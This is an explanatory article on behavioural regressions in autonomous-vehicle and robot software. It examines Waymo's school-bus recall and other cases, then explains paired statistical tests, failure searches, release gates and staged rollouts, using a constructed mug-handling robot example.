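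Tesla blamed the new release for introducing the fault, so this is a documented regression, but it is a poor example of a behavioural one. The fault came from a breakdown between two parts of the system, much like the mismatched units in the earlier mug example. It is also unclear whether 10.3 was better at ordinary driving, because Cristovao mentions another fault that disabled Autopilot on city streets.

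Knowing the trigger is useful to anyone who tests updates, because a team that started every test with the car fully awake would never have seen the false braking, however many kilometres it drove.

### When Waymo's cars began passing school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. Its cars would slow or stop for a school bus, then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Drivers must wait until those signals end because children may be crossing.

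In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which it deployed widely in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road.

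A simplified model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a car moves off whenever

$$qB > W$$

where $q$ is its estimate of the chance that it is blocking the bus, $B$ is the cost it assigns to blocking, and $W$ is the cost it assigns to moving too early. Let $B$ be 2 and $W$ be 1. If the old software puts $q$ at 0.2 beside a loading bus, the car stays where it is. If the new software puts $q$ at 0.6, the car drives off, although nobody has changed either cost. The new predictions could be more accurate in traffic as a whole and still be wrong here.

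Waymo's remedy stops the car from prioritizing clear passage for other vehicles over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. In the model, this means ignoring $B$ in that situation, so the car no longer depends on a good estimate of $q$.

The Waymo case is much closer to a behavioural regression than the Tesla one. Nothing was broken, and the car moved because of a decision its software made. The behaviour also got worse in a group of cases that an engineer could have described in advance. The definition also requires higher success, which remains unproven because Waymo did not publish a measure of success for the two versions.

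The date also depends on Waymo's own account. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), it thought earlier similar incidents were likely, given how far the cars had driven. It then asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), for the software version in each incident and every relevant change since March 2020. It also asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus. With that information, investigators could compare violation rates before and after the August release.

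### The violations and the fix

The first event that Waymo linked to the fault happened on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 8 km/h for a bus and then carried on. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a side street, then drove around the front of a school bus and down its other side while students were getting off. These may have been the same event.

In October, Waymo's engineers found the cause of a rise in the number of its cars passing school buses. The company decided on 30 October to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and installed it between 5 and 17 November. It decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after the cars had received the fix.

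Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin's school district counted more violations, using cameras on its buses. In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, refers to 19 incidents and asks whether Waymo would stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

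*3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (Transport Topics) reports that five of the 19 incidents came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Installation had only begun that day, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. That explanation is less likely for later violations. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*), and CBS News reported at least four violations since the update. Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations, but their count began in May 2025, before the August release (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

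On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. It said that most of the incidents in its earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. The problem therefore continued, but the fix may still have helped, because incidents had more time to accumulate after the update. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the installation, and about 50 weeks between the end of the installation and the new inquiry.

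Suppose the incidents before the fix all fell in those nine weeks, and NHTSA counted incidents for the full 50 weeks afterwards. If the fix had no effect, about 85% of the incidents would come after it. If only 60% did, the weekly rate fell by nearly three-quarters. School holidays and changes in the size of the fleet would alter these figures. NHTSA's public summary gives no total, so either result is possible.

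Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Citations can miss violations, because someone has to record them first. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most early reports came from Austin because its buses had enforcement cameras, while Atlanta relied on chance witnesses.

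### A wrong answer from a remote worker

At least one violation after the fix had a different immediate cause. The NTSB, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not regulate vehicles, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. It then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

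The car correctly waited at first, then proceeded after a person mistakenly told it that it could. This software version could pass a test of the driving software alone, because the failure also required the mistaken answer. To catch the problem, engineers would have to include wrong answers in their test cases and check whether the car keeps waiting when its cameras show flashing lights. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined a probable cause.

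### Defects with no guilty release

Two other Waymo recalls involved equally worrying behaviour, but neither report links the fault to an update. One concerned flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. This was an unsafe continuation, because the car detected the hazard but responded inadequately. Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), covers software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have been present for four years.

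The other recall concerned freeway construction zones. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in six incidents, and in May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The affected software again dates back to March 2022.

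Waymo resumed freeway driving in June after an update. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways because of several construction-zone incidents, and Waymo filed a further recall over closed lanes. An update can therefore fail to solve a safety problem that it did not cause.

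Waymo immediately restricted its service in both cases, avoiding places at risk of flooding and limiting freeway trips, but it did not do the same for the Austin schools.

### Assertive driving by design

Some behaviour that looks like a fault is deliberate. Waymo built its cars to get out of the way of buses because a driverless car that waits too long can hold up everyone behind it. Cruise faced complaints about its cars blocking traffic before its 2023 collision. A more assertive car may make better progress and annoy fewer people, but the school-bus incidents show the risk when it misjudges whether to go or wait.

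Tesla once went further and programmed its cars to break a traffic rule. A feature in FSD Beta let them roll through all-way stops at up to 9 km/h. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, a car did this only if visibility was good, it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less.

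These conditions make the feature less reckless than it sounds, because rolling through at walking or jogging pace harms no one if nobody is there. But the car can check only whether it has detected a pedestrian, and a full stop gives it more time to detect one it has missed. By removing the stop, Tesla reduced the protection against errors in the detector it relied on to make rolling safe.

A new version that finishes trips faster but runs more stop signs is a behavioural regression, even if its designers intended the change. The designers might reasonably argue that the legal rule is a poor measure of danger, but to support this they would need evidence about pedestrians the vehicle fails to detect.

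### Better than human drivers on average

Waymo defended its overall record when it announced the school-bus recall. Its chief safety officer said in a statement that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (a reduction of about 92%), as quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also gives company figures of 80% fewer crashes causing injury and 91% fewer causing serious injury.

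These differences are large, and Waymo has driven far enough for them to be worth taking seriously. Its cars passed 100 million miles (160 million km) in July 2025 and were adding about two million miles a week that autumn. But the press reports give the percentages without a margin of error or the mileage behind each one. Suppose human drivers would have had 12 crashes of some type over the same distance, and Waymo had one. The reduction is 92%, with a 95% interval from about 54% to nearly 100%. If Waymo had 20 crashes against an expected 240, the reduction would be the same, but the interval would narrow to 87–95%. The interval will usually be wider for serious crashes because they are rarer.

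The crash figure for human drivers also has to come from similar roads, at similar times, with the same rule for what counts as a crash. A taxi that stays on city streets should not be rated safer for avoiding the dangers of country roads, and minor crashes that people never report would make human drivers look safer than they are.

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates could fail to reveal a bad update. The August software was in wide use for at most nine weeks, or about 18 million of the roughly 130 million miles driven by then. If the crash rate had doubled in those weeks, an overall reduction of 80% would have shrunk only to about 77%. Passing a school bus affects the crash rate only if the car hits something, and none of the cars did. But even if each of Austin's 24 violations had carried a 12% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 1 in 20 chance of no collisions.

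Waymo also claims to be better than human drivers around school buses, while Koopman roughly estimates that it commits perhaps ten times as many violations. The available counts are compatible with either claim. Waymo told CBS News that human drivers in Austin had been committing over 10,000 violations a year. Waymo had 24 in half a school year, about 0.5% of the roughly 5,000 that human drivers would commit in that time at that rate. Waymo did worse than human drivers if its cars made up less than about 0.5% of encounters with stopped buses, and ten times worse if they made up about 0.05%. Waymo also credits the district with reducing human violations, and a lower human count would raise both percentages.

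A crash outside a Santa Monica school shows another difficulty with comparisons. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h, while Waymo's model predicts that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h. This is good evidence that the car braked quickly, but the comparison puts the human driver in the same situation, so it does not show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly beside a school. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave there.

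### Whether a lower total is enough

Under the principle of positive risk balance, an automated vehicle is acceptable if it causes less harm overall than the driving it replaces. The principle assumes that harm to one person can be weighed against harm avoided by another, and that keeping the vehicle off the road would leave more dangerous drivers in its place. A reader commenting on Koopman's essay argued that people commit moving violations every day, so if automated cars prevent many deaths but do worse in a few rare situations, refusing them would cost lives.

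That is a strong argument for having Waymo's cars on the road, but a much weaker one for the August update. The cars were already being compared favourably with human drivers before that release, so both versions might share this advantage. To justify the update by its total effect, Waymo would have to show that the new version caused less harm than the old one.

Koopman also suggests ways to keep most of the benefit while reducing the risk at school buses, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Stopping the service during school journeys, as Austin asked, could increase total harm. In an invented example, the trips in those hours would cause 15 units of harm with human drivers and 3 with Waymo, including any harm at school buses. If people drove themselves instead, total harm would rise by 12 units. A detour around the buses would avoid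 most of that increase, so a believer in positive risk balance should prefer it to stopping the service.

Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a lower total does not excuse negligent driving or shifting risk onto particular people. The negligence argument depends on the premise that a driver owes care to whoever is in front of the car at the time, and cannot make up for a dangerous act by driving well elsewhere. Koopman observes that a person who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably lose their licence, while Waymo's software faced no visible penalty from state regulators.

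The best reply is that the software drives two million miles a week, as much as about 8,000 people who each cover 13,000 miles a year. Among that many people, two dozen violations in a few months might not be remarkable. But those people would make different mistakes, and punishing one of them would do little to prevent the others' mistakes. A fault in shared software can recur in every car until the company corrects it, which is a good reason to restrict the fleet sooner than the number of violations per mile would suggest.

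The objection about shifted risk assumes that the people who bear the added danger differ from those who benefit. Children at a bus stop did not choose to ride in a robotaxi, but they also cross other streets and may benefit from cars that hit fewer pedestrians. Suppose a child's traffic risk is 12 units on ordinary streets and 0.5 at the bus stop. If automated cars cut the street risk to 1 but multiply the bus-stop risk by ten, the total falls from 12.5 to 6. If the bus-stop risk started at 3 units, the total would instead rise from 15 to 31.

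The first result would answer the complaint that children are worse off, but not the complaint about negligence, because the company could have kept the streets safer and still made its cars wait for the bus. The second result would be a serious objection even if injuries fell across the whole city.

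## Testing a new version against the old one

Waymo's public figures do not show whether its August release was less safe overall than the version before it. A team with a robot arm and a simulator can test whether its own update is less safe by running both versions on the same cases. In the constructed mug example, the old controller broke a safety rule in 30 of 200 cases and the new one in 41. The engineers need to know whether chance could explain the 11 extra unsafe cases.

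### Before the first rollout

The engineers first write down the safety rules, along with the groups of cases and the tolerance that define a behavioural regression. Fan and colleagues never base a limit on the behaviour of the policies they are testing, which keeps the results from influencing the rules.

The criteria for success must be precise enough for two people to apply them the same way. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recall a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, then put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two of the researchers thought it had failed and a third thought it had succeeded. The paper recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and someone else apply them.

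Both versions then run from the same 200 starting states. Nobody can reproduce a starting state exactly on a physical arm, but laying a reference photo over the live camera image helps to put the mug back in nearly the same place. The person scoring the versions should not know which is running, and the versions should take turns within one session. In tests by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts, then in 0 of 8 from the same starting conditions after someone reorganised the lab. If they had first tested a new version after the move, they might have mistaken the effect of the move for a fault in the new version.

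The engineers also save the full trace and the result of every case. Traces can show when a case passed without the robot doing the task. In 5 of the 200 simulated scenarios in *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026), the goal test passed after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, so a policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. Individual results make it possible to compare the two versions case by case with a paired test. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) compares two variants of a robot policy on 10,030 scenarios and finds a difference of 0.51 percentage points, which is within the noise for two independent runs. A paired test might have been more sensitive, but the paper does not report the outcome of each scenario.

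### Counting the cases that changed

The mug engineers do have these outcomes:

| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version safe** | 154 | 16 |
| **Old version unsafe** | 5 | 25 |

The new version fixed 5 unsafe cases, created 16 and left 25 as they were. A test that uses only the totals, 30 unsafe cases for the old version and 41 for the new, gives a p-value of about 0.15. If the two versions were equally safe, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time.

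McNemar's test uses only the 21 cases that changed. If the versions were equally safe, each of those cases would be as likely to get worse as to get better, like a coin toss. With $b$ cases getting worse and $c$ getting better, the exact p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}$$

For 16 against 5, this is about 0.027, so luck is a much less convincing explanation. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses the same formula for paired trials on a real robot, but switches to an approximation when 25 or more cases have changed.

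The estimated increase is $(16-5)/200$, or 5.5 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 1 to 10. If the engineers ignored the pairing, the interval would run from −2 to 13.

### What pairing adds, and what breaks it

Some cases are hard for both controllers, such as those with a badly cluttered shelf. Pairing removes much of that shared difficulty from the comparison. If $U$ is 1 for an unsafe rollout and 0 for a safe one, then

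$$\text{Var}(U_{\text{new}}-U_{\text{old}})=\text{Var}(U_{\text{new}})+\text{Var}(U_{\text{old}})-2\,\text{Cov}(U_{\text{new}},U_{\text{old}})$$

The covariance is large when both versions fail on the same cases, as they did on 25 here. If the engineers tested each version on a separate, unrelated set of cases, they would need about 570 rollouts per version instead of 200 to get an equally narrow interval.

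If the two versions' unsafe rollouts overlapped only by chance, they would share about 6 cases. The new version would then add about 35 violations and eliminate about 24, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.19. The test would still be valid, but pairing would no longer help.

Contact can remove much of the overlap between the two versions' rollouts. A mug that meets the shelf edge half a millimetre higher may slide over it instead of catching, so a tiny difference in motion can lead to a completely different rollout. Random numbers can cause divergence too. Two controllers with the same seed get the same noise only while they draw random numbers in the same order, and one extra draw by the new version shifts everything after it. Using separate random streams for the starting scene, the camera delays and the controller prevents this. In *Revision, Not Restart* (2026), the policies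 share a starting state and their initial randomness, then each responds to its own observations. Matching cannot go much further, because the two robots soon have different observations.

The engineers can measure the remaining noise by running the old version twice from each of the 200 starting states. Suppose the two runs give different results in 10 cases, with about five violations occurring only in the first run and about five only in the second. Noise could then explain all five cases where the new version avoided a violation, and about five of the 16 where it introduced one. To find out which changes are real, the engineers can run both versions several more times from the starting states where their results differed.

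Evaluators who repeat a test on the same seed should not count the repeats as new cases. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) compares a policy with and without an intervention three times on each test seed, and treats each seed as one unit. The researchers use bootstrapping: they draw seeds at random with replacement, keep each seed's repeats together and recalculate the difference, 20,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. A similar problem arises when a robot works without resets, because each job starts from whatever the last one left behind. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory tasks, therefore recommends treating a whole run as one observation or allowing for the dependence between its jobs.

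### When a test finds no difference

If the engineers had run only 50 cases, with outcomes changing at the same rates, about five cases would have changed. Even if all five had got worse, the exact p-value would have been 0.0625, and the engineers would probably have reported "no significant difference" although the new controller was more dangerous.

The same happens in real comparisons of success. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) had two policies each try 100 times to put a carrot on a plate. One succeeded 68 times and the other 76, and none of the researchers' tests could tell them apart. That is a reason to withhold judgement rather than conclude that the policies are equally good.

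A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. It starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least a stated margin $\delta$, and rejects that only if the evidence is strong enough:

$$H_0: R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}}\ge\delta \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}}<\delta$$

$R$ is the rate of unsafe rollouts, and $\delta$ can be the tolerance from the definition of a behavioural regression. For $n$ matched cases, the new version passes at the 5% level if the upper limit on the increase is below the margin:

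$$\frac{b-c}{n}+1.645\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}<\delta$$

The formula is approximate, and an exact method is safer when few cases have changed.

With a margin of 2 percentage points, the new mug controller fails because its upper limit is about 9 points. If the engineers retrain it and the next version introduces four new violations and eliminates four old ones, the observed increase is zero, but the upper limit is 2.3 points, so this version also fails. If they double the number of cases and see eight of each, the upper limit falls to 1.6 points and the version passes.

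The margin must be based on what the owner can accept. In a kitchen where the arm places 50 mugs a day, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to one more unsafe rollout a day. That may be reasonable for light knocks against a shelf but not for blows to a person's hand. Small losses can also add up. Five successive versions that each lose just under 2 points could together lose nearly 10, so testers should compare every version with a fixed earlier one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

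A very large test can show that a new version is less safe than the old one but still within the allowed margin. If unsafe behaviour increases by 1 point, with an interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the version passes with a margin of 2 points even though the whole interval is above zero.

### When nothing goes wrong

Some harms are so rare that neither version causes one during testing. If each rollout has a probability $p$ of causing the harm, $n$ independent rollouts all avoid it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

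$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a risky behaviour that never appears in 300 rollouts could still have a true rate of about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 rollouts without the behaviour, and the result would apply only to the mix of conditions in the test.

A test with no breakages is also weak evidence about whether an update made things worse. If the old controller breaks one mug in 1,000 tasks and the new one breaks three, the new one still has about a 41% chance of breaking none in 300 rollouts.

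### Severity and the worst cases

McNemar's test does not count the 25 cases in which both mug controllers broke a rule, but the new controller might have broken it more badly. Suppose the new controller's peak force was higher in 18 of those cases and lower in 7. The same coin-toss formula then gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is some evidence that violations have become more severe.

For all 200 cases, the engineers can compare the average severity of violations, or look at a tail average, the mean of the worst few results. With the peak forces in order from highest to lowest, the average of the worst 5% is

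$$T_{5\%}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}F_{(i)}$$

Suppose the average force across the ten rollouts with the highest forces is 29 newtons for the old version and 41 for the new one. An average over all rollouts would hardly reflect this change, because most rollouts involve little force. But ten rollouts are not many, and replacing one impact of 41 newtons with one of 91 would raise the average of the ten by 5. The engineers should therefore report a confidence interval, computed by bootstrapping the test cases while keeping the old and new versions' results for each case together.

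Paired analysis works for any graded measure. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits claims that shrinking a language model barely reduces its accuracy. The audit's equivalence test requires answers to be either right or wrong, so the researchers had to exclude a claim about a graded score for image captions. They point out that resampling the pairs would have handled it.

### Many measures and many conditions

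A team that tests ten independent safety measures at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Holm's correction reduces this chance. With ten measures, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. The mug result's p-value of 0.027 would fail the first step if it were one of ten, so it is good evidence only if the engineers named the overall rate of unsafe rollouts as their main measure beforehand.

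This correction makes real harm harder to detect. Requiring the new version to pass a non-inferiority test on every measure avoids that problem. If the new version is worse than the old one by more than the margin on any measure, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. However, a safe version is also more likely to fail when it has to pass every test. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all of them only 35% of the time.

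The engineers had also planned to look at four conditions separately:

| Condition | Cases | New violations | Cured violations | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Late camera images | 40 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Cluttered shelf | 30 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Mug far from its usual place | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

The regression for late images is 20 percentage points and remains significant after Holm's correction, since its p-value of 0.008 is below 0.05/4. A team that tested only nominal conditions would have found no regression. The overall figure of 5.5 points depends on how many difficult cases the engineers included, so they cannot use it to predict violations in a real kitchen without knowing how common each condition is there.

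Similarly, in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), Toyota Research Institute's robot-learning team found that policies that started from a large shared model succeeded more often on average than policies trained from scratch for one task. But in ordinary conditions, the shared-model policy did significantly worse on one of 16 simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down. In 89 of 200 rollouts, the robot never moved away from its starting position.

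*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tests 14 policies on 8,000 matched pairs, with and without a change in the scene during the task. The main count includes rollouts that never reach the point where the change would happen, because removing them would select cases by how the robot behaved and leave a different set for each policy.

### Searching for failures

Random cases rarely reveal rare failures, so engineers can also search for such failures directly. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues did this in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, the planned replacement for TCAS, in simulated encounters. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 m) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically.

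The search chooses the random seed at each step, and the seed determines how the simulated pilots manoeuvre when the system has given them no instruction. It tries many sequences of seeds and spends more effort on those that have scored well. A sequence scores highly if its steps are probable and it ends in a near collision, or at least brings the aircraft close together. If the score ignored probability, the search would mostly produce far-fetched encounters that no system could handle.

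The differential version runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds. One copy contains the system under test and the other the baseline. The total score is

$$E^{(1)}-E^{(2)}+\sum_t\big(\log\rho_t^{(1)}+\log\rho_t^{(2)}\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the likelihood of step $t$. $E$ is a fixed reward if the copy ends in a near collision, and otherwise minus the closest distance between the aircraft. The score is therefore highest when the first system fails, the second keeps the aircraft well apart and the encounter is fairly likely.

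Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best sequences from each. They found 28 near collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, from 10 of the starting positions. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39 that happened only with TCAS, from 22 positions. In some of the ACAS X failures, an aircraft was climbing or descending very fast. ACAS X tends to alert pilots later than TCAS, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time to react when the aircraft are closing quickly.

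This resembles a behavioural regression because ACAS X was clearly better on average. In large random samples, the same prototype had 17% to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS and gave about half as many alerts. Lee and colleagues judged all 28 failures to be rare in practice, so accepting the new system was reasonable, but its designers learned from the search where TCAS still did better.

The number of failures found by such a search does not give a failure rate, because the search chooses the pilots' movements to cause trouble. When Lee and colleagues searched for failures of an earlier ACAS X prototype on its own, 18 of 100 starting positions led to a near collision. Under random sampling from the same model of air traffic, the later prototype had a rate of under 2 in 10,000. The prototypes differed, but most of that thousandfold gap must come from the search. A search that finds nothing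 is also inconclusive, since it may have missed a failure.

To get a rate, engineers can describe the kind of case the search found and then randomly sample cases of that kind. For the mug arm, the search could vary the image delay, the clutter and the mug's position, using the robustness margin (how far the trace is from breaking a rule) instead of the distance between aircraft. It might find that the new controller often hits the shelf when images are late and the mug hangs low in the gripper. If 30% of randomly chosen cases of this kind are unsafe, and such cases make up 2% of tasks in the kitchen's logs, they add 0.6 unsafe rollouts per 100 tasks.

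Lee and colleagues also mention a 2018 application to self-driving cars, which used deep reinforcement learning for the search. The failures are harder to test physically. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, developmental flight tests cover only a few encounters in which the aircraft can stay safely apart. Engineers testing a robot arm, however, can recreate many of the failures with a padded shelf and a cheap mug.

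### How many rollouts researchers use

In 2024, Kress-Gazit and colleagues complained that robotics papers often gave a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs or the starting conditions. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues said that 10 to 60 physical trials per setting was usual. The Toyota team used 50 physical or 200 simulated rollouts for each task, policy and condition. It ran the physical trials blind and in random order.

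*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, calculates that estimating a single success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 physical rollouts. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. The survey also cites an audit of LIBERO results in which many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

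Paired comparisons are now appearing in robotics papers. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compares versions of a robot system on 100 matched kitchen episodes (20 tasks with five seeds each) and reports how many episodes changed from failure to success and how many from success to failure. *Mulligan* (2026) does the same on physical robots with blind scoring, and its paired tests use only starting states that both policies attempted in the same session. Both papers compare success using McNemar's test, which works equally well for comparing safety.

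### Stopping early

An ordinary test requires a fixed number of rollouts. If engineers check the p-value after every few rollouts and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05, they will report a false difference more than 5% of the time. Sequential tests allow repeated checks without raising this error rate. STEP, a sequential test by Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, spreads the permitted 5% error over a maximum number of trials and works out in advance which results justify stopping. In a towel-folding comparison with success rates of 56% and 92%, it needed 19 of the 50 planned trials per policy.

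STEP works only for yes-or-no outcomes. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to any score between 0 and 1, such as partial progress or a suitably scaled peak force. Their method keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of rollouts:

$$X_{n+1}=X_n\,\big[1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\big]$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method adjusts using earlier results. If the new version's true average is no higher than the old one's, the chance that $X$ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the test can stop as soon as $X$ reaches 20. When the test scored partial progress instead of success, it needed about 45% fewer rollouts on physical robots and 70% fewer in simulation than always running 50 or 200 per policy and task.

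For the mug controllers, let $r$ be 1 for an unsafe rollout and keep $\xi$ at 0.5. Each case where only the new version breaks a rule multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and each case where only the old version does halves it. After 16 cases of the first kind and 5 of the second, the evidence is $1.5^{16}\times0.5^5$, or about 20.5, just enough to conclude that the new version breaks rules more often. If the new violations had come early, the engineers could have stopped testing well before the 200th case.

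Stopping a test early is sensible when the evidence shows harm, but less sensible when it shows only that the new version succeeds more often. In the towel comparison, 19 trials were enough to establish which policy folded better, but 19 rollouts without a safety violation would still be compatible with a violation rate of nearly 15%, by the exact form of the rule of three.

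## Deciding whether to release a new version

In the constructed mug example, the new controller raises the success rate from 80% to 89%, but it also raises the rate of unsafe rollouts from 15% to 20.5%. Whether the engineers should install it depends on how they combine these figures.

### Sums, products and gates

The simplest method subtracts a penalty for unsafe rollouts from the success rate:

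$$\text{score}=S-wR$$

$S$ is the success rate, $R$ is the rate of unsafe rollouts, and $w$ is the number of placed mugs the owner would give up to avoid one unsafe rollout. The new controller gains 9 points from its higher success rate and loses $5.5w$ points from its higher rate of unsafe rollouts, so it scores higher than the old one when $w$ is below about 1.64.

The owner can estimate $w$ from the likely damage. Suppose a chipped mug costs ten times what a placed mug is worth, and unsafe rollouts do no other harm. If one unsafe rollout in ten chips a mug, $w$ is 1 and the new controller is the better choice. If one in five does, $w$ is 2 and the old controller is better.

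The problem with a weighted sum is that enough success can offset any amount of harm. With $w=1$, a new version would score higher if its success rate rose by 20 percentage points, even if the share of rollouts that break safety rules rose by 19.

Multiplying the success rate by the share of safe rollouts gives the old controller a score of $0.80\times0.85=0.68$ and the new one $0.89\times0.795=0.71$. This method doesn't require choosing a weight, but it still allows higher success to offset lower safety. At 89% success, the new controller could be unsafe in up to 23.6% of rollouts and still match the old one's score.

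Engineers can also apply the penalty within each rollout, as Rasouli and colleagues do for each subgoal. For the mug controllers, this gives the rate of safe successes, which is slightly higher for the new version. However, once a rollout has scored zero, further damage does not lower its score.

A release gate is a condition that a new controller must meet before it may control the robot, no matter how high its success rate is. If the gate allows the share of unsafe rollouts to rise by at most 2 percentage points, the new mug controller fails the gate.

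Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, combines gates with a weighted sum. A simple version is

$$\Psi=\prod_g \mathbf{1}(s_g\ge\theta_g)\times\sum_j w_j s_j$$

where $s_g$ is the score on a critical measure and $\theta_g$ is its minimum. Failing any of these minimums makes the whole score zero. The sum covers everything else, with weights $w_j$. Ando treats a measure as critical if failing it would make the robot unfit for use however well it did its tasks. Safety and the handling of updates are critical, while high running costs usually just make the robot less worthwhile.

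This seems better than either method alone, but it is a proposal without data, and Ando sets no universal thresholds. Gates can also pass one version and reject another that is nearly identical. With a limit of 2 percentage points, a version with an increase of 1.9 points passes and one with an increase of 2.1 points fails, although they differ by only one rollout in 500.

### Releasing in stages

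Qin and colleagues propose releasing a new version in seven stages, so that it gains control of the robot gradually. The last column of the table applies these stages to the constructed mug example.

| Stage | What happens | Mug example |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Engineers record the version's origin, permissions and dependencies, but it cannot run the robot | They note the added demonstrations and reinforcement learning |
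| Compatibility checks | Software compares its interface, permissions, behaviour and recovery with what the system expects | Both versions send movements in the same units |
| Sandbox | The version runs in isolation, with added noise, delays and missing tools | Late images lead to more impacts with the shelf |
| Shadow run | It receives live inputs and proposes actions while the old version keeps control | It proposes a faster approach to the shelf |
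| Gated activation | It takes control if the gate for that setting allows it | It may run only when nobody is near the arm |
| Monitoring | Software watches for worsening success, violations and recovery | It counts contact forces above 20 newtons |
| Rollback and audit | The old version returns if necessary, and engineers keep the full history | The old controller takes over again |

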